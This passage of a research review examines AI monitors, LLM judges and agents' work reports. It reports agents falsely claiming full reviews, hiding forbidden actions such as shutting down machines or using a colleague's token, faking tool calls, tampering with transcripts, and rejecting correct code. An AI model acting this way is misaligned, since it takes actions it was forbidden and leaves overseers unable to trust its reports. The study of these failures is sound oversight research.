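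Telling the models to first rule out other causes reduced the rate to zero for Opus 5, 13.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 38.9% for GPT-5.5, and made no difference for the other two. But GPT-5.6 Sol then declined to answer in 34.0% of the cases with sufficient evidence, up from 24.3%.

These logs are synthetic. On 218 public logs of real agent failures, the five models found the decisive step in 10% to 24% of cases with the full text, and in none after the researchers removed the content. The models needed complete records there too, but still missed most of the causes when they had them.

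### How much a record can show

Most records are neither perfectly revealing nor useless. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, extends the limit to the cases in between. Let $P_0$ be the distribution of records that clean runs produce and $P_1$ the distribution that faulty runs produce. The total variation distance $\mathrm{TV}(P_0, P_1)$ measures how far they differ, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if no record could come from both. If $A$ is the set of records that a monitor clears, its recall $r$ and false-alarm rate $f$ satisfy

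$$r - f = P_0(A) - P_1(A) \le \mathrm{TV}(P_0, P_1),$$

because the total variation distance is by definition the largest such difference that any set can produce. When the distance is zero, recall can't exceed the false-alarm rate, as in the argument about twins.

Suppose 30% of faults leave a mark that no clean run has, and the other faults leave records that look just like those of clean runs. The distance is then 0.3. A monitor that never raises a false alarm can catch at most 30% of the faults, so its clean report can at best reduce the odds of a fault to 70% of what they were.

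Xu applied this to services that handle several customers at once. The monitor had to judge whether a reply had drawn on another customer's data. That question involves two runs, because it asks whether the reply would have changed if the other customer's data had been different. In the main test, clean and faulty transcripts had the same distribution, so a single transcript contained no useful evidence. The table shows the average of recall and the share of clean runs correctly cleared, in per cent, where guessing scores 50.

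| What the monitor received | No rule | Rule for comparing |
|---|---|---|
| One transcript | 50.5 | 50.4 (second run imagined) |
| One transcript and a real second run | 65.8 | 90.0 |
| One transcript and the correct value | 68.2 | 100.0 |

Monitors could not replace a second run by imagining one. Their guesses about what it would contain were right only 1.2% of the time, mostly because they repeated the value they had already seen. Monitors that received the correct value without a rule for using it still lost much of its benefit, so they needed both the value and a rule.

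Monitors that saw a single transcript performed at chance even when it was longer, across a range of 2 to 64 turns of conversation and tool use, because the additional turns had no bearing on the question. When monitors had a second run and the comparison rule, five of seven did at least as well on long transcripts as on short ones, but the other two lost up to 39 percentage points.

The monitors also underperformed when a single transcript did contain the evidence. In some cases the reply gave the wrong kind of value, such as a blood type when the customer had asked for an address. A 20-line program caught all of these without false alarms, while nine language models averaged 60.9% on the same measure. Adding one sentence that told the monitor to check whether the value was of the right kind raised the average for seven of them from 58.9% to 83.8%. Naming what to check also made a large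 difference with clinical notes.

These monitors, which include GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are old by now, and newer ones may well need less prompting. The older monitors answered "cannot verify" in only 12.6% of cases that could not be decided from the transcript.

Xu also ran into a false absence report while preparing the study. Two LLM judges reviewed the 40 kinds of personal data in the first version of the test and objected to none. A simple statistical test then found that the other customer's value was the larger or later of the two in 25 of 28 comparable cases, a bias that let monitors beat chance without using the evidence. Correcting it overturned three of the study's findings. The judges could see the whole set, so missing records can't explain why they overlooked the pattern.

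### Violations that a judge missed with full logs

*Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 300 tasks for AI agents, provides the most direct evidence against relying on records alone. Many of the tasks forbid certain actions, such as emailing someone the user never authorised or closing a ticket before its problem is solved. A program checks the agent's tool calls against these rules. It also checks audit logs kept by the simulated email, calendar and other services, so the evidence doesn't depend on the agent's account.

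Ye and colleagues compared this program with an LLM judge, Gemini 3 Flash, on more than 2,000 runs by five models. The judge received the full transcript, including every tool call, and the source code of the grading program. It missed 12 of the 27 safety violations the program found. Two people reviewed these 12 cases without knowing which system had flagged them, and judged all 12 to be violations.

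The judge did no better when the researchers gave it the complete audit logs, which suggests that missing records were not the problem. It missed the same 12 violations and raised two false alarms on 50 clean runs, up from none. On a larger set of runs by 14 models, without the audit logs, it missed 37 of 96 violations.

These results don't contradict the proof. The transcript already contained every tool call, so for these violations the audit logs may have added little to what the judge had. The experiment shows that a judge can have sufficient records and still miss what is in them. Its input also included the rules, as grading code, so it didn't have to work out what to look for. It failed to apply an explicit rule reliably across a long record, which a program can do easily.

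The comparison favours the program because it uses only the 27 violations that the program found, so the program could not have missed any. Human reviewers checked a control set of 50 cases that both the program and the judge had cleared of a safety or robustness problem, and they disagreed with the verdict in two. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, is a fast, inexpensive model, and a stronger one might have missed fewer violations.

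### What remains of the view

The coverage of the records limits how far an absence report can be trusted, and many AI judges fall well below that limit. The view is right that the records cannot answer some questions, but wrong if it means that good records make the reporter's ability unimportant. If a fault would leave the log unchanged, a better judge will not help and the operator has to record more. If the fault would show in the log, as in Claw-Eval, the operator needs a better way to check what is already there, and more logging may not help. Planting known faults can show which of the two applies.

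A deterministic check is the obvious choice where someone can write the rule down, but a clean result rules out only what the rules describe, and a language model has to judge the rest. Mohammadi's checker, which has eight rules, caught every planted fault of four types and none of the other two, because no rule checked the sequence of tools or the reply. A ninth rule, requiring the standard sequence of steps, caught all 50 cases in which the agent had looked up the order instead of the policy, with no false alarms on the scripted clean runs. But it also flagged 27 of the 47 real-agent runs that the original checker had passed, 25 of them because the agent had escalated the case more than once.

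Coverage also depends on what the reporter examined. If an agent has a complete set of files but never opens some of them, its work supports no conclusion about those files, even if it reports a full review in its final message.

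## The view that agents report more checking than they did

Suppose a user asks an agent to review 100 files. The agent opens 60 of them, finds two faults, and writes that it reviewed every file and found nothing else. If one of the other 40 files contains a third fault, the agent missed it because it never opened that file, not because of its attention mechanism, its training data or incomplete records. On this view, many false absence reports arise this way.

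The best argument for this view is that overstated checking is easy to establish, because the agent's log records which files it opened. If an agent says it read a file it never opened, that claim is false whether or not the file contains a fault.

### OverclaimBench

Smyth and colleagues built OverclaimBench from five long but feasible review tasks. Three involve code: a security audit of a billing service, a review of an infrastructure configuration, and a decision on whether a payments service is ready for release. In the other two, the agent vets 240 mathematical proofs or turns a software team's 519 planning documents into a brief. Each task contains one to four planted faults, such as a backup job that reports success when it has failed. All the files for a task fit into every model's context window (the text it can take in at once), so no agent had to skip any for lack of room. The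 prompts put no pressure on the agents and included a request to state how they had scoped the review.

The rule for when an agent has "touched" a file is lenient. For each file, the researchers list the lines that occur in no other file. If one of these lines appears in the output of a tool call by the agent or its subagent, the file counts as touched. A single hit from a keyword search is enough, but a file name alone is not.

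An LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.8, then read each agent's final message and saved report alongside the list of untouched files. It sorted the incomplete runs by whether the agent falsely claimed a full review, did not disclose the gap, or admitted it.

Twelve models did each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks, which left 1,140 runs. The agent left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of them. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs, the agent claimed a full review, and in another 27.5% it did not disclose the gap, so 80.4% were misleading. The table gives percentages, and the last three columns cover only the incomplete runs.

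| Model | Left a file untouched | Claimed a full review | Did not disclose the gap | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 | 64 | 19 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 59 | 0 | 41 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 74 | 2 | 25 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78 | 56 | 40 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82 | 34 | 56 | 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 58 | 37 | 5 |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 10 | 66 | 24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 55 | 30 | 15 |
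| GLM-5.3 | 60 | 52 | 13 | 35 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 | 58 | 8 | 33 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 | 63 | 22 | 15 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 | 74 | 9 | 18 |

An agent's claim of a full review was therefore weak evidence on these tasks that it had done one. Agents made the claim falsely in 409 runs and could have made it truthfully in at most 366, so at least 53% of such claims were false, even by the lenient rule. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a full review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. Some of the true claims also rested on partial reading, since 17.8% of the runs that touched every file read fewer than half of the lines.

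Selective reading is arguably a sensible way to work, since an experienced reviewer searches for the risky parts of a repository and doesn't open every file. An agent that does the same without saying so has not necessarily said anything false, so the 52.8% is firmer evidence than the 80.4%. The choice of measure matters most for Grok-4.6, which misled in 76% of its incomplete runs by the broad count but made a false claim in only 10%. An agent's silence about what it skipped is harder to defend here than it would be elsewhere, because the prompt asked about scope. Nor does the value of selective reading excuse an agent that claims to have read files it never opened.

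The judge is another weak point. A program calculated which files each agent had touched, but the judge had to decide whether a phrase like "I reviewed the repository" counted as a claim to have read every file. Mistakes in these decisions could change the last three columns of the table but not the first.

The rates also shouldn't be applied to ordinary work. Smyth and colleagues made the file sets large and scattered the evidence across them, partly because simpler sets did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have made the test harder for Anthropic's models.

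### Unread files and missed faults

Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the planted faults, compared with 32.4% for agents that touched every file. Agents that did not disclose that their review was incomplete missed 42.0%.

This is a correlation, and the false claim probably didn't cause the missed faults. Agents that admitted their gaps missed the most, 76.8%, partly because admissions were common in the proof review, where the faults were hardest to find. The result depended on whether the agent had read the evidence. Agents reported 83.2% of the faults when all the relevant lines had appeared in their tool output and 1.8% when they had not. The false claim does harm later, because a user who doesn't know about a gap has no reason to have someone check the remaining files.

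The 83.2% figure supports the view that most of these misses came from searches the agents never made. But agents also missed about one in six faults after the evidence had been in front of them. In a side experiment, Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof to sign off. In some runs, the model restated the faulty step in its correct form and then certified the proof. It also asserted that every step had a justification, although the faulty step alone had none. The researchers suggest that the model recognised a familiar argument and described that instead of checking the one on the page. Image models make a similar mistake when they report a bicycle's missing handlebar as visible.

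### Delegating the reading to subagents

If agents skip files because reading them is tedious, dividing the work among subagents might help. Smyth and colleagues tested this in 1,200 further runs with six Claude and GPT models. Half the runs required the agent to use subagents, and half forbade it.

| | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
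| Planted faults reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews that claimed to be full | 60.5% | 50.3% |
| Incomplete reviews that were misleading | 80.7% | 93.8% |

The researchers conclude from the last row that subagents increase coverage but do not improve honesty. However, users received fewer misleading reports overall. These fell from 276 of 600 runs (46%) to 183 (30.5%) because far fewer reviews were incomplete. The incomplete reviews that remained, of which Claude Opus 5 had only six, may also have been unusual.

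Delegation also makes overclaiming harder to define. Subagents usually return condensed summaries, so the main agent may not know which files they skipped. If it then claims to have checked everything, the evidence against that claim is in the subagents' logs, and the false report is partly due to missing records. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's admission that Claude Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims to users without verifying them.

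### How much a final report contains

In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared coding agents' final reports with their logs in 5,115 sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the actions.

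A short report isn't dishonest, since a report that mentioned every action would be as long as the log, but it gives the reader little information about what the agent did. When a language model saw only the report and tried to reconstruct the types of action in the log, its F1 was 0.20. Reports were only 1.6 percentage points less complete in sessions where the developer later changed the agent's code than in the others, so thin reports were normal rather than a sign that something had gone wrong.

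About 63% of the claims stated that the agent had done something, 32% stated an outcome, and 5% (1,075 claims) stated that the agent had not done something. The last figure understates the number of absence reports, because claims such as "All tests pass", which means that no test failed, count as outcomes.

The researchers check a claim such as "I edited the config" by looking for a log entry that names the file. They accept "I did not modify the config" if no entry touches the file. This second rule assumes that anything missing from the log did not happen, and it can err in both directions. A command that changes every file in a folder may alter the config without naming it, so a false claim would pass. If the agent opened the file only to read it, the rule as stated would reject a true claim.

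Rules like these settled 45.2% of the claims, and an LLM judge decided nearly all the rest. To test the judge, the researchers coded 99 of its claims by hand without seeing its verdicts. The judge found support in the log for 67% of them and the human coding for 36%. The two agreed on 55 claims, but some agreement would happen by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.556 - 0.455}{1 - 0.455} \approx 0.185,$$

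where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore draw no conclusion from the judge's figure that 35.3% of claims lacked support. Their hand coding of 99 claims can't replace that figure, because they chose the claims to cover the judge's different verdicts rather than to represent all claims. They did find clear examples of unsupported claims. In one session the agent reported that all tests passed, but it had never run them, and the log contained only file reads and text searches.

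The same study suggests how some false claims might arise. When agents departed from their stated plans, their reports resembled the plan more than the log (a rank correlation of 0.55 between departure and resemblance). An agent that planned to run the tests and then skipped them might report them anyway. But part of this correlation follows from the way the researchers measured resemblance. For a report $R$, a plan $P$ and a log $L$, their index is

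$$\frac{\mathrm{LCS}(R,P) - \mathrm{LCS}(R,L)}{|R|},$$

where LCS is the length of the longest sequence of action types that two records share in the same order. If the agent carries out its whole plan in order, everything in $P$ is also in $L$, so the index can't be positive. Only a departure from the plan makes a positive value possible.

### False claims in real work reports

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, had people label the claims. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of 435 work reports from SWE-chat (37.2%). This is far above the 2% of sessions in which Zhang found severe misrepresentation of success, but Yang and colleagues counted any report with even a minor claim that went beyond the records. They did not count claims as false when the records couldn't settle them. They present the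 figure as a description of their sample, not an estimate for all sessions.

They also analysed 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user challenged them. The most common type was overstated completeness, with 110 claims. In one case, an agent reported that all changes were in place, but part of the page it was supposed to update still had the old controls. This sample over-represents errors that users noticed and agents conceded, so the proportions may differ among errors that nobody caught.

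An agent can also run a real check and still falsely report that nothing was found. In one case, an agent ran a linter, a program that looks for errors and bad style in code, and filtered the output to keep only lines containing the word "Checked". The remaining line showed that the linter had checked 236 files and applied no fixes. The agent reported "All clean". But this linter can print the same line when it has found problems, and a later run found a formatting error. The agent had run the check but filtered out part of the result, and may well have believed its report.

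Admissions of failure seem much more reliable than claims of completion. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build or improve other agents, the records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion. In one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol vouched for the final version of a program, although it had never run that version. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. With so few cases, the true rate of false admissions could be as high as 16%.

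Checking a report against the log is also easier than searching for an unnamed omission, because the report supplies the claims to check. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim in a report with the log. It caught 87.0% of the false or unsupported claims and wrongly flagged 2.2% of the others. When they simply asked the same model to find unfaithful claims, it caught 59.7% and wrongly flagged 4.2%. By the odds formula in the first section, a pass from the detector multiplies the odds that a claim is false or unsupported by 0.13, compared with 0.42 for the simple request. The detector's real performance may be lower because, as the researchers acknowledge, it may share errors with their labels.

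### When the agent has the facts

An agent might give a false report because it has lost track of what it did. Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) tested this in *The Agent Knew*, using simulated office and computing tasks in which one fact, such as a line in a policy, decides whether an action is allowed. Among runs in which the agent had seen that fact and took the forbidden action anyway, the share followed by a false report was 5% for Gemma-4, 7% for gpt-oss, 46% for Qwen3.8 and 71% for Muse, all open-weight models.

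In some of these reports, agents falsely said that they had not done something. In one run, Muse shut down a group of computers that it had been told not to stop. It then asked for permission as if it had not yet shut them down, was refused, and reported that it had not stopped them. In the main test, which pooled Muse, Gemma-4 and gpt-oss, 70% of reports were false after a late request like this, compared with 8% otherwise.

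Agents losing track of what they did explains little of their false reporting. When the researchers gave the agent an accurate log of its actions just before it wrote its report, the rate of false reports after belated requests fell only from 80% to 71%.

Asking for more care could even backfire. According to Fayyazi and colleagues, a generic reminder to re-check the report against the actions taken increased false reports. They also tried a form with four fields: what the agent did, the evidence for it, any limitations, and the next step. In one test, the form cut Muse's false reports from 83% to 33% but raised gpt-oss's from 16% to 42%.

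In one gpt-oss run, the form prompted a false absence report that the agent would not otherwise have made. The agent had used a colleague's personal access token, which the rules forbade. When asked for an ordinary report, it did not say whose token it had used. On the form, under "limitations", it wrote that no step had involved a policy violation or an error. In its written reasoning, the agent noted whose token it was but never mentioned the rule, so it may not have recognised that there was a violation to report.

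The labels again come from a model, Qwen3.8, which judged whether each report was false and was also one of the four models tested. Another language model, acting as a blind annotator, checked those judgments and agreed that about nine in ten of the reports Qwen3.8 had called false were false.

### What developers say about their own models

Developers now test for overclaiming and describe it in system cards, the documents they publish about a model's abilities and risks. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in the cards for its Claude 5 models, and that OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding traffic in its card for GPT-5.6. Fayyazi and colleagues cite a case from the GPT-5.6 preview's card in which the model knowingly marked an equation it had not verified as "computed and verified".

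*Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, describes failures from 886 sessions of internal use. The model skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. But the same card reports a large improvement. According to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), Fable 5 gave dishonest summaries of its coding work in 4.6% of cases, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6.

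In OverclaimBench, Fable 5 gave a misleading report in 40 of 100 runs. This doesn't contradict the 4.6% figure, which comes from a different test, but a buyer who saw only that figure would expect far more reliable reports than Fable 5 gave on long file reviews.

Overclaiming also differs from lying on instruction. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 follows system prompts that ask it to assert things it knows to be false more often than recent Claude models do. In OverclaimBench, nobody asked the agents to say anything false.

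### Whether training rewards apparent success

Smyth and colleagues suggest that models learn to overclaim because training rewards the appearance of success. In reinforcement learning, a grader often gives a single score to a whole run. If the grader sees only the final message, it can't distinguish work the agent did from work it merely reports. Admitting that 40 files remain unread may then score lower than falsely claiming to have read them all.

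The same thing could happen with a grader that never makes a mistake. If the training tasks are easy enough that the model always does the work it reports, the habit of doing the work and the habit of saying it is done earn the same reward. The model could learn either one, and nobody would notice which until it faced a long, tedious task.

Some direct evidence supports this explanation. OpenAI's o3 model made false claims about its own actions, which OpenAI attributed to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. Yang and colleagues cite Qwen-AgentWorld, in which a model trained to predict tool output learned to add assurances of success. This raised its scores from an LLM judge without making its predictions more accurate. METR's finding that models cheat most on its hardest tasks also fits the explanation, because the harder the work is, the more effort a model avoids by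 only claiming to have done it.

None of this shows that rewards caused the false claims in OverclaimBench, and Smyth and colleagues did not test for that. OpenAI has since trained models to admit failure on impossible tasks, yet the later GPT-5.6 models still misled in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. The old incentive may persist, or practice with impossible tasks may not carry over to tedious ones.

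A simpler explanation is that models imitate how such reports are usually written. Code reviews tend to end with an assurance that the reviewer looked at everything, and a model could learn to copy this from ordinary text without being rewarded for it. Researchers could separate the two explanations by training two copies of a model on the same review tasks. One copy's grader would see only the final message, while the other's would compare that message with the log. If both copies overclaimed equally often, the first grader's inability to see the log would probably not be the cause.

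The second grader would need a log that the agent can't alter. In the Hugging Face incident, some agents expected a scorer to inspect their transcripts and tested ways to tamper with them. METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts.

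## Whether people also find absence harder

If people overlook missing things as selectively as models do, absence itself is probably part of the difficulty; otherwise, the cause is more likely to be how current models are built or trained. In the photo test by Luo and colleagues, people spotted missing parts far more reliably than any model, which favours the second explanation, but the question named the part to look for. For decades, psychologists have studied people under less helpful conditions, mostly with simple shapes.

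### Searching for something that lacks a feature

In *Search Asymmetry*, Treisman and Souther (1985) showed eight students cards with 1, 6 or 12 circles. In one condition, the students looked for a circle with a short line through its base among plain circles. In the other, they looked for a plain circle among circles with lines. Half the cards contained the target. The table shows how many milliseconds each additional circle added to the response time.

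| Target | Target on the card | No target on the card |
|---|---|---|
| Circle with a line | 4.0 | 2.9 |
| Plain circle | 19.7 | 38.9 |

The circle with a line stood out however many plain circles surrounded it. The students took longer to find the plain circle as the number of circles increased, and they missed it 13.9% of the time on cards with 12 circles. Error rates in all other conditions were below 4%.

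Treisman and Souther's explanation resembles the attention view of AbsenceBench. Early vision has detectors for simple features, which cover the whole scene at once. If only the target has a line, any activity in the line detectors reveals it. If every circle except the target has a line, those detectors are active anyway, and the viewer has to check the circles one at a time. Someone who checks $N$ circles in turn needs $(N+1)/2$ checks on average to find a target and $N$ checks to establish that there is none. Each extra circle should therefore add twice as much time when there is no target, and 38.9 is almost exactly twice 19.7.

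So people, too, can find a missing feature harder to detect than an added one. But this doesn't show that absence itself is the cause. Gupta, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Search Asymmetry*, built a model of human eye movements on an image network that had learned only to classify photos. It reproduced the direction of the human asymmetry in five of six classic experiments, such as finding a curved line among straight ones faster than the reverse. When the researchers retrained the network on photos with altered statistics, the asymmetry disappeared or changed. People and models may therefore share a bias because they learned from similar scenes. (The network never had to report an absence, since every display contained the target.)

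One of the six experiments also shows that a missing feature isn't always harder to find than a present one. People find a shape without an intersection among crosses faster than they find a cross among shapes without intersections.

Animals and people show a similar bias in learning, called the feature-positive effect. They learn more easily that an extra mark on a display predicts a reward than that its absence does, although the two rules are equally informative. *Stage 2 Registered Report* (Mazor, Moran and Fleming, 2021) mentions this general difficulty in forming associations with absence. If language models learn in the same way, they could neglect absences even when their training data include them.

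In their own experiments, Mazor and colleagues flashed one of two shapes on a screen and asked participants which it was and how confident they were. Among 134 people who had to tell Q from O, answers of "Q", the letter with the extra stroke, came 37 milliseconds faster and with more confidence than answers of "O". The researchers found similar advantages for tilted over vertical lines and for curved over straight ones. They had also predicted that confidence would be a poorer guide to accuracy when the feature was absent, but the results mostly didn't support this. For C and O, confidence was a better guide when people reported the O, which lacks the open ends of a C. People's hesitation about absence therefore doesn't mean they are worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

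### Knowing that one would have noticed

In *Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model*, Mazor (2025) argues that people can judge something absent only if they believe that they would have noticed it. A shopper who sees an oat milk carton knows that the shop has oat milk. In Mazor's example, the shopper also wants a durian, a fruit with a powerful smell, but smells nothing. Before giving up, the shopper sniffs a mandarin, which provides no information about where the durians are but shows that the shopper's nose works.

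A simple model of detection makes the point precise. Let $d$ be the chance of detecting a thing that is there, and $g$ the chance of answering "yes" without having detected anything. Then

$$P(\text{yes} \mid \text{present}) = d + (1-d)g, \qquad P(\text{yes} \mid \text{absent}) = g.$$

These are the recall and the false-alarm rate. Putting them into the odds formula from the first section gives

$$\frac{1-r}{1-f} = \frac{(1-d)(1-g)}{1-g} = 1-d.$$

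In this model, how strong a "no" is as evidence depends only on $d$, the observer's ability to detect the thing. An observer who doesn't know $d$ can't know how strong that evidence is. An AI monitor has the same problem, because it can't learn from an agent's log how many faults it tends to miss.

People do seem to use such self-knowledge when they report that something was absent. Mazor describes experiments by Strack and colleagues, who led some participants to believe that common words are easier to remember than rare ones, and others to believe the opposite. In a later memory test, the first group was more likely to say that common words had not been on the list.

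Mazor and Fleming, in *Efficient search termination without task experience*, tested whether people need practice to make good judgments of absence. They recruited 1,187 people online to search for a red dot and left it out of the first four displays. When the display contained only blue dots, each additional dot added 0.15 milliseconds to the time people took to answer "absent". When it mixed blue dots with red squares, each additional item added 18.41 milliseconds. People could therefore judge absence quickly among blue dots, as if they already knew that a red dot would stand out, before they had seen a single target.

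This self-knowledge is incomplete. A reversed N stands out among normal Ns, yet people search the whole display before concluding that there isn't one.

The philosopher Anna Farennikova disagrees that noticing an absence requires inference. She argues that someone who returns to a café table and finds their laptop gone sees at once that it is missing. Mazor replies that the same person would not conclude this if a waiter were blocking the view, so even this impression depends on what the person expects to be able to see. Precise expectations also make absence easier to notice, as when J is missing between I and K. This fits the view that a reviewer first needs a list of what should be there.

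### When faults are rare

People also miss more targets when targets are rare, a weakness called the low-prevalence effect that matters for oversight. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts a study in which Wolfe and colleagues had people search simulated baggage images. When the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets people missed rose from 7% to 30%. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that trained radiologists and airport screeners are also susceptible.

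*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It found a large shift in people's threshold for reporting a target when targets were rare (1.80 standard deviations), but no significant change in their ability to tell targets from other items. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies reported the largest effects and usable data were available for fewer than half of the eligible comparisons.

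Signal detection theory separates the two quantities. With $z$ for the inverse of the normal distribution function, sensitivity $d'$ and threshold $c$ are

$$d' = z(r) - z(f), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(r) + z(f)].$$

Suppose that Wolfe and colleagues' searchers had a false-alarm rate of 10% when half the bags contained a target. With a recall of 93%, their sensitivity (d′) would be 2.76. If d′ stayed the same while recall fell to 70%, the false-alarm rate would fall to 1.3%. A "no" would then multiply the odds of a target by 0.30 instead of 0.08.

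Observers can be right to be more reluctant to report a target when targets are rare. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, an observer should report a target only when the evidence favours it by more than $(1-b)/b$ to one, where $b$ is the base rate. The threshold is 1 to 1 when half the bags contain a target and 99 to 1 when one in a hundred does. This reluctance is a bad policy when a miss is far worse than a false alarm, as it is with a weapon in a bag.

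People who check mostly safe AI output are in a similar position. In the example from the first section, 39% of the flagged transcripts were unsafe, compared with only 2.2% of the cleared ones. The effect would therefore be strongest when people spot-check the cleared transcripts, which is the check that is supposed to reveal what the monitor missed. A language model that reads each transcript in a separate call can't be affected in this way, because it has no memory of the previous ones.

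The laboratory results may exaggerate the problem for such reviewers. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, and people who clear agent logs seldom get such feedback. In one study of road hazards, the effect appeared only with feedback. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people erred in the other direction and began to count borderline cases as targets.

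What might help also depends on why people miss targets. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most of the misses to lapses of attention, based on a study of 60 people who searched for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials. Other researchers blame a habit of pressing the "absent" key.

Remedies have had mixed results. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven, including pairs of searchers and forced delays. Only inserting short bursts of trials with many targets and feedback raised detection of rare targets. It also raised false alarms, as one would expect if it moved the threshold. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that rewards reduce the effect. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*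 found that inserting catch trials (test cases with a known target) did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each image.

### Physicians reviewing AI drafts

None of these experiments asked people to find an unnamed omission in a document. Biro and colleagues (2025) came closer by planting errors in AI-drafted messages to patients and having physicians review them. Fox and colleagues report that the physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and about the same share of the objective errors. Fox and colleagues infer that the asymmetry is characteristic of LLM judges rather than of reviewing in general, though they call the comparison only indicative. They did not test human reviewers on the clinical notes in their own study.

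In their results with a Gemini judge, the design that caught about a fifth of the omissions also caught 90.9% of the commissions. It was not much worse than the physicians at catching omissions, but far better at catching commissions. The physicians may therefore have lacked the asymmetry mainly because they also missed most of the commissions, which a model finds easily.

Careless reading could also hide a real difference. Suppose the physicians read only 35% of the drafts closely and caught 95% of the errors and 70% of the omissions in those drafts. Overall, they would have caught 33% of the errors and 25% of the omissions, both within the reported range. The 25-point difference in the closely read drafts would have shrunk to 8 points overall.

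The tasks also differ. Fox and colleagues' judges could compare each note with a transcript, whereas a physician reviewing a reply to a patient has to judge what the reply should have covered, which may depend more on medical knowledge than on comparison. The physicians' catch rates also mean little without their false-alarm rate.

By contrast, *For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical documentation, suggests that omissions may be particularly hard for human reviewers to spot. The evidence on physicians is therefore too limited to show whether they share the models' weakness.

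### A fair comparison

In a fair test, people and models would receive the same transcripts and notes. Some notes would contain one planted omission, some one planted commission and some neither. No person should see a note both with and without its planted fault, since comparing the two would reveal the fault. People and models would score each note they saw from 0 to 10, so that the researchers could set thresholds that gave both groups the same false-alarm rate. The researchers would then compare how much lower recall was for omissions than for commissions in each group.

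Time is harder to match, because a model can read a note in seconds. The researchers could test people with and without a strict time limit, and models with and without reasoning. If unhurried physicians caught both kinds of fault equally well while a model with ample reasoning did not, inattention could no longer explain the physicians' result.

Such a test would need about 460 independent readings of notes with an omission, and as many of notes with a commission, to have the usual 80% chance of distinguishing a recall of 25% from one of 33%. That is feasible if a large share of the notes are faulty. If only 2% contained an omission, as might happen in real use, people would have to read 23,000 notes to get 460 such readings. A separate, smaller experiment could vary the share of faulty notes to measure how much people's recall falls when faults are rare.

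Giving half the participants a list of facts to check would help identify the cause. If, with the list, people found omissions as easily as commissions but models still did not, people's main difficulty would be thinking of what should be there, and models would have a further problem.

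## Whether AI reviewers can say that code has no defect

Researchers can check an absence report more reliably for code than for clinical notes, because they can run a program and see whether it fails. A reviewer can err by approving faulty code (a false acceptance) or by rejecting correct code (a false rejection). Stricter instructions tend to reduce false acceptances and increase false rejections.

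These errors affect a clean report very differently. If a reviewer approves 1% of faulty programs and 98% of correct ones, then by the odds formula in the first section, an approval multiplies the odds of a defect by about 0.01. If the reviewer becomes so strict that it approves only 40% of correct programs, the factor rises only to 0.025. Its approvals are still strong evidence that the code is correct, but they are rare, and its rejections are weak evidence of a defect.

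### Correct programs that models reject

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models a written requirement and a short Python program and asked whether the program met it. The models could not run the code. The study used more than 700 tasks from three benchmarks, and each task had a correct and a buggy version of the program. One prompt asked only for a yes or no, another also asked for an explanation, and the longest asked for corrected code as well.

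On the 164 tasks of the HumanEval benchmark, GPT-4o rejected 43 correct programs when it gave only a verdict and 120 when it also had to explain and fix. The number of buggy programs it accepted fell from four to zero. Asking Mistral Small for an explanation had the opposite effect, lowering its false rejection rate on HumanEval from 35.9% to 31.1% and raising its false acceptance rate from 6.7% to 14.6%.

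Jin and Chen also sorted 4,190 of the explanations for false rejections. In nearly half, the AI reviewer claimed a logic error, often without giving an input on which the program would fail, and 14.1% relied on a requirement that the task didn't contain. This analysis assumes that the rejected programs were correct.

### When "correct" is a false absence report

Farrag (2026) checked that assumption in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* by repeating the experiment with six newer models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, and adding Java programs. The table shows the percentage of programs labelled correct that the models rejected.

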